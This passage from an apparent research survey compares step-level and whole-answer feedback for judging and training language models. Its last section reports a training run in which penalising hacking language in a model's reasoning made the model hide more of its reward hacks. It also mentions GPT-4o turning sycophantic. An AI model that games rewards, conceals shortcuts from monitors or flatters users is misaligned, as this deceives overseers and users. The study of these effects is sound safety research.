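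*JuICE* (2026) tested newer models on mistakes about culture and language in answers written for readers in four countries. Native speakers confirmed every error in the answer key. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51 at marking error spans and 0.57 at deciding whether a sentence contained an error. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six best judges were weakest at spotting missing cultural context, finding only 19% to 31% of those errors.

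### How closely planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted errors can be much subtler than natural ones. *Time to REFLECT* also examines real failures by research agents to check its list of error types. In a real case of poor expression, a report on Canada's weapons policy broke down into strings of repeated words, such as "autonomous" many times in a row. The planted example of the same type only drops the "s" from "admits". A judge that misses the dropped "s" might easily catch the repeated words, so a low score on planted errors may understate how well the judge would do in practice.

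Planting can also make errors too easy to find. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. This gives better evidence that the error caused the failure than an expert's reading of a log can. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one agent, which plays text games, no written reasoning follows the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out all of the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already score almost perfectly on them. Without a check for such clues, a near-perfect score does not show that a judge can recognize a mistake.

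Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a medical order, to check whether the judges were merely noticing tampering. These edits had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

A planted set usually contains about as many faulty examples as sound ones. If one record in 100 were faulty, Ghafouri estimates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% at one in 20. Planted sets also usually contain similar numbers of each error type, while real work does not. Judges were good at spotting wrong patients, doses and units, although MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. They were worse at spotting skipped laboratory checks and orders that the agent falsely claimed to have placed. Both were among the most common problems in the agents' unedited runs, so the judges' average on planted errors probably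 overstates how well they would detect the agents' own mistakes.

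## Training and revision experiments with part-level and whole-response feedback

Researchers also compare part-level and whole-response feedback by training a model on each kind, or having a model revise its answers with each, and checking which produces better answers. These experiments test how much usable information a score provides, which can differ from how accurately it identifies errors.

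### Credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that earned high rewards. If a single reward covers the whole answer, training has to work out which parts earned it. This is the credit-assignment problem. The simplest method gives every token the same credit or blame:

credit for each token = reward for the whole answer − average reward

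If the paracetamol answer fails because of "twelve", its 99 correct words become less likely too.

Comparing many answers can show which claim is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct dose, "eight", in half of its answers and "twelve" in the other half, and each of its 11 other claims is right 90% of the time. An answer passes only if all 12 claims are right. Answers with "eight" then pass 31% of the time and answers with "twelve" never pass, so training favors "eight". But if each of the other claims were right only half of the time, answers with "eight" would pass about once in 2,000 attempts, and the reward would carry almost no information about the dose. A label on each claim would mark "twelve" as wrong every time it appeared, however many of the other claims were wrong.

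### Similar answers with different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison, on a language task, of process feedback, which covers each step, and outcome feedback, which covers only the final answer. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on those with the right final number, then repeated the process. For process feedback, the team trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

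Some models also had help from a reward model, a second model trained to predict whether a solution is good. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right. A step reward model learns from people's judgments of where the first major mistake occurs. In this table, each system writes 96 solutions and then selects one. The last column covers only solutions with the right final answer, and counts those with at least one wrong step:

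| Training | How the system selects a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer feedback | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer feedback | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

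Without a reward model, training on part-level feedback and training on outcome feedback gave nearly the same final accuracy, but outcome feedback left far more faulty reasoning, a difference that a test of final answers would not reveal. One solution stated that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the right number of masks.

The size of the gap in reasoning errors is uncertain. Annotators checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The error rate for the model trained with outcome feedback was 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model trained on human-written solutions, the rates were 4.8% and 18.0%. The models also differed in more than the unit of feedback, since the outcome-feedback model learned from its own solutions and the other learned from people's.

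The last two rows better isolate the effect of the reward model's training, and they differ by only about nine of the 1,319 test problems and two of the 200 checked solutions. The step reward model also started as a copy of an outcome reward model, so the two were not independent.

Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the similar results. The outcome reward model's predictions for individual steps matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. The model had apparently learned to check the reasoning, perhaps because that was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

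### Step labels for choosing solutions

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team used MATH, a much harder set of problems, and collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, but did not train the model that wrote the solutions.

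The step reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and scores the whole solution by multiplying those probabilities. The solutions it picked had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote. The outcome reward model did worse than majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

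The researchers trained these two reward models on different solutions. For step labelling, they mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, while the outcome reward model had a random sample about ten times as large. They therefore ran a smaller experiment, training several reward models on the same solutions. Their large step reward model labelled these solutions in place of humans, giving either a label for each step or one verdict per solution. A third set of labels came from checking final answers.

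Step labels gave the best results for every amount of training data. Verdicts on whole solutions came second, ahead of the final-answer check, which approves solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they added only that mistake's position to the verdict on a faulty solution and nothing to the verdict on a correct one. Their better results are therefore strong evidence that locating errors is useful.

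Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information.

### How the two studies differ

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues, and used easier problems. In the smaller OpenAI experiment, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, which fits Uesato and colleagues' 2022 result. Step labels did better when both kinds of label were plentiful.

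Uesato and colleagues trained the models that wrote the solutions and had people check the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues instead tested how well reward models selected solutions, and graded the selections by their final answers. The resulting accuracy figures do not show how many of the selected solutions had sound reasoning throughout.

### Step and outcome rewards in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers now often derive them from outcomes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods. Math-Shepherd has a model continue a partial solution several times and rates the latest step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. OmegaPRM uses tree search to collect such labels on a larger scale, and RL Tango trains a step checker directly on outcome rewards.

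Step labels based on continuations measure the chance of success from a given point in a solution, which is related to correctness but not identical to it. If seven of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight succeeds after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. However, it could also be a correct step that leads into a calculation the model often gets wrong. A wrong step can also get a high score if the model recovers from it.

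Step reward models also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing ones typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. Both methods score individual steps, so the finding is evidence against this way of building a scorer rather than against step-level scoring.

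Step checks are also useful after training. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) tests a system for financial questions that checks intermediate arithmetic and the sources of its citations as it works, without access to the right answers. Outcome rewards are central to training reasoning models because a program can check the outcome with very little computation. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

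### Separate rewards for different faults

Most writing has no final number to check. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues proposed training on localized rewards, with a separate reward model for each kind of fault. For long answers to questions, one model covered irrelevant or repetitive text, one covered factual errors, and one covered missing information. In the paracetamol answer, the factual reward would be lower for the sentence with "twelve" but not for the sentence about liver disease. The completeness reward came at the end of the answer because missing information has no location in the text. Training used a weighted sum of the three rewards.

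### Training on liked and disliked spans

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the spans they liked and disliked in long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. The 277 usable answers contained 1,303 disliked spans, and each yielded a pair of texts that differed by one revision.

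The researchers trained the model to prefer the later version in each pair. The main baseline used ordinary preferences between two answers that the model had written independently. Four people then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new requests, and an LLM judge compared answers to 138. The ratings work like Arena's:

| Pairs used for training | Rating from people | Rating from LLM judge |
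|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1,383 | 1,355 |
| Two separate answers, one preferred | 1,465 | 1,376 |
| Original and its first revision | 1,525 | 1,435 |
| Original and its final revision | 1,612 | 1,617 |
| Each version and the next | 1,634 | 1,629 |

The 169-point lead over ordinary preferences corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons between the two models. There were only 263 human comparisons across all the models, so the true lead could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The LLM judge's larger set of comparisons supports the ordering.

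Training on each small revision was 22 points better than training on the original and final versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The final version is a whole response, so most of the gain did not require part-level training pairs. That gain could have come from the marks and reasons that guided the revision, or from revision itself. Testing a model that revised its answers without any marks would help distinguish these explanations.

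Marking added little to annotation time, which rose from 419 seconds for comparing a pair of answers to 455 seconds for marking and comparing them. Annotators agreed moderately on overall preferences (a kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so different marks could all be reasonable. A developer can use such marks to improve a model, but cannot safely assume that unmarked text is free of faults.

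### Error marks and scores as guides to revision

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FINEST*, compared fine and coarse feedback without training a model. They had GPT-4o evaluate and revise 3,000 answers to sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether terminally ill people should have a right to euthanasia. The evaluation covered content (potential harm, such as bias against a group or an opinion), logic (coherence, missing steps and repetition) and appropriateness (whether the answer responds to the question in its context).

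One kind of feedback listed the faulty sentences, with an error type and an explanation for each. The other gave each category a score from 1 to 7 and a written reason. In two control conditions, GPT-4o received only the definitions of the error types, or revised without any guidance. The table shows how much the share of faulty sentences fell, relative to the original answers:

| Guidance for the revision | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
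|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Definitions only | 34.7% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Marked errors | 38.2% | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Category scores with reasons | 29.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |

Marked errors helped most with content, and scores with reasons helped most with logic and appropriateness. This makes sense because an evaluator can mark a biased phrase where it occurs, but a failure to answer the question is usually a problem with the whole response. In the researchers' example, an answer never says whether Koreans view homosexuality negatively, so the evaluator has to mark every sentence as unresponsive.

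In the control conditions, definitions alone produced most of the improvement in content that marked errors did, and more than the scores did. For appropriateness, marked errors were only about three points better than no guidance. The feedback may therefore account for little of any improvement over the original answer.

The scores also came with written reasons, which could quote a faulty phrase or explain what was missing, so the experiment does not compare marks with scores alone. A score of 3 alone would not have indicated what to change. GPT-4o also graded the revisions it wrote, so it may have given higher grades to changes that suited its own way of grading.

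Professional annotators preferred the score-guided revision to the original overall in 88% of 150 cases. They did not compare these revisions with the ones guided by marked errors, so the result supports revising the answers but does not show which kind of feedback is better.

### Useful feedback and accurate measurement

If changing only the kind of feedback trains a better model, the new feedback must carry information that training can use. Individual scores can still be inaccurate. Suppose a labeller judges each step correctly only 60% of the time, with random mistakes. The majority of 100 such labels on the same kind of step will be right about 97% of the time, so a model trained on all of them can learn the correct pattern. But a single label is a poor basis for telling a user that a particular step is wrong.

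The outcome reward model in the 2022 study learned to judge steps fairly well from final-answer labels, even though these labels are a crude measure of whether each step is right. Conversely, a pass-or-fail check of a very hard problem may be perfectly accurate but useless for training, because every attempt fails.

Feedback can also improve training through features other than its accuracy, such as an explanation, a suggested correction or a larger number of examples. To show that a score diagnoses errors well, researchers need to compare it with errors whose presence and location are known, using outputs that have not been optimized against that score.

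### Training pressure on written reasoning

That last condition matters because training on a sign of a fault can remove the sign without fixing the fault. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Such shortcuts often appear in a model's written reasoning, which makes the reasoning useful for detecting them. Google has published results from a training run in which the reward depended directly on what a model wrote in its reasoning.

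*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026). During a small training run that was not part of any production model, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

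In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, language about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning suppressed the language, but weaker evidence that the pressure caused the increase in hacking, because hacking can also increase during training for other reasons.

Optimizing approval of whole responses carries a similar risk, as when OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training and the model became sycophantic.
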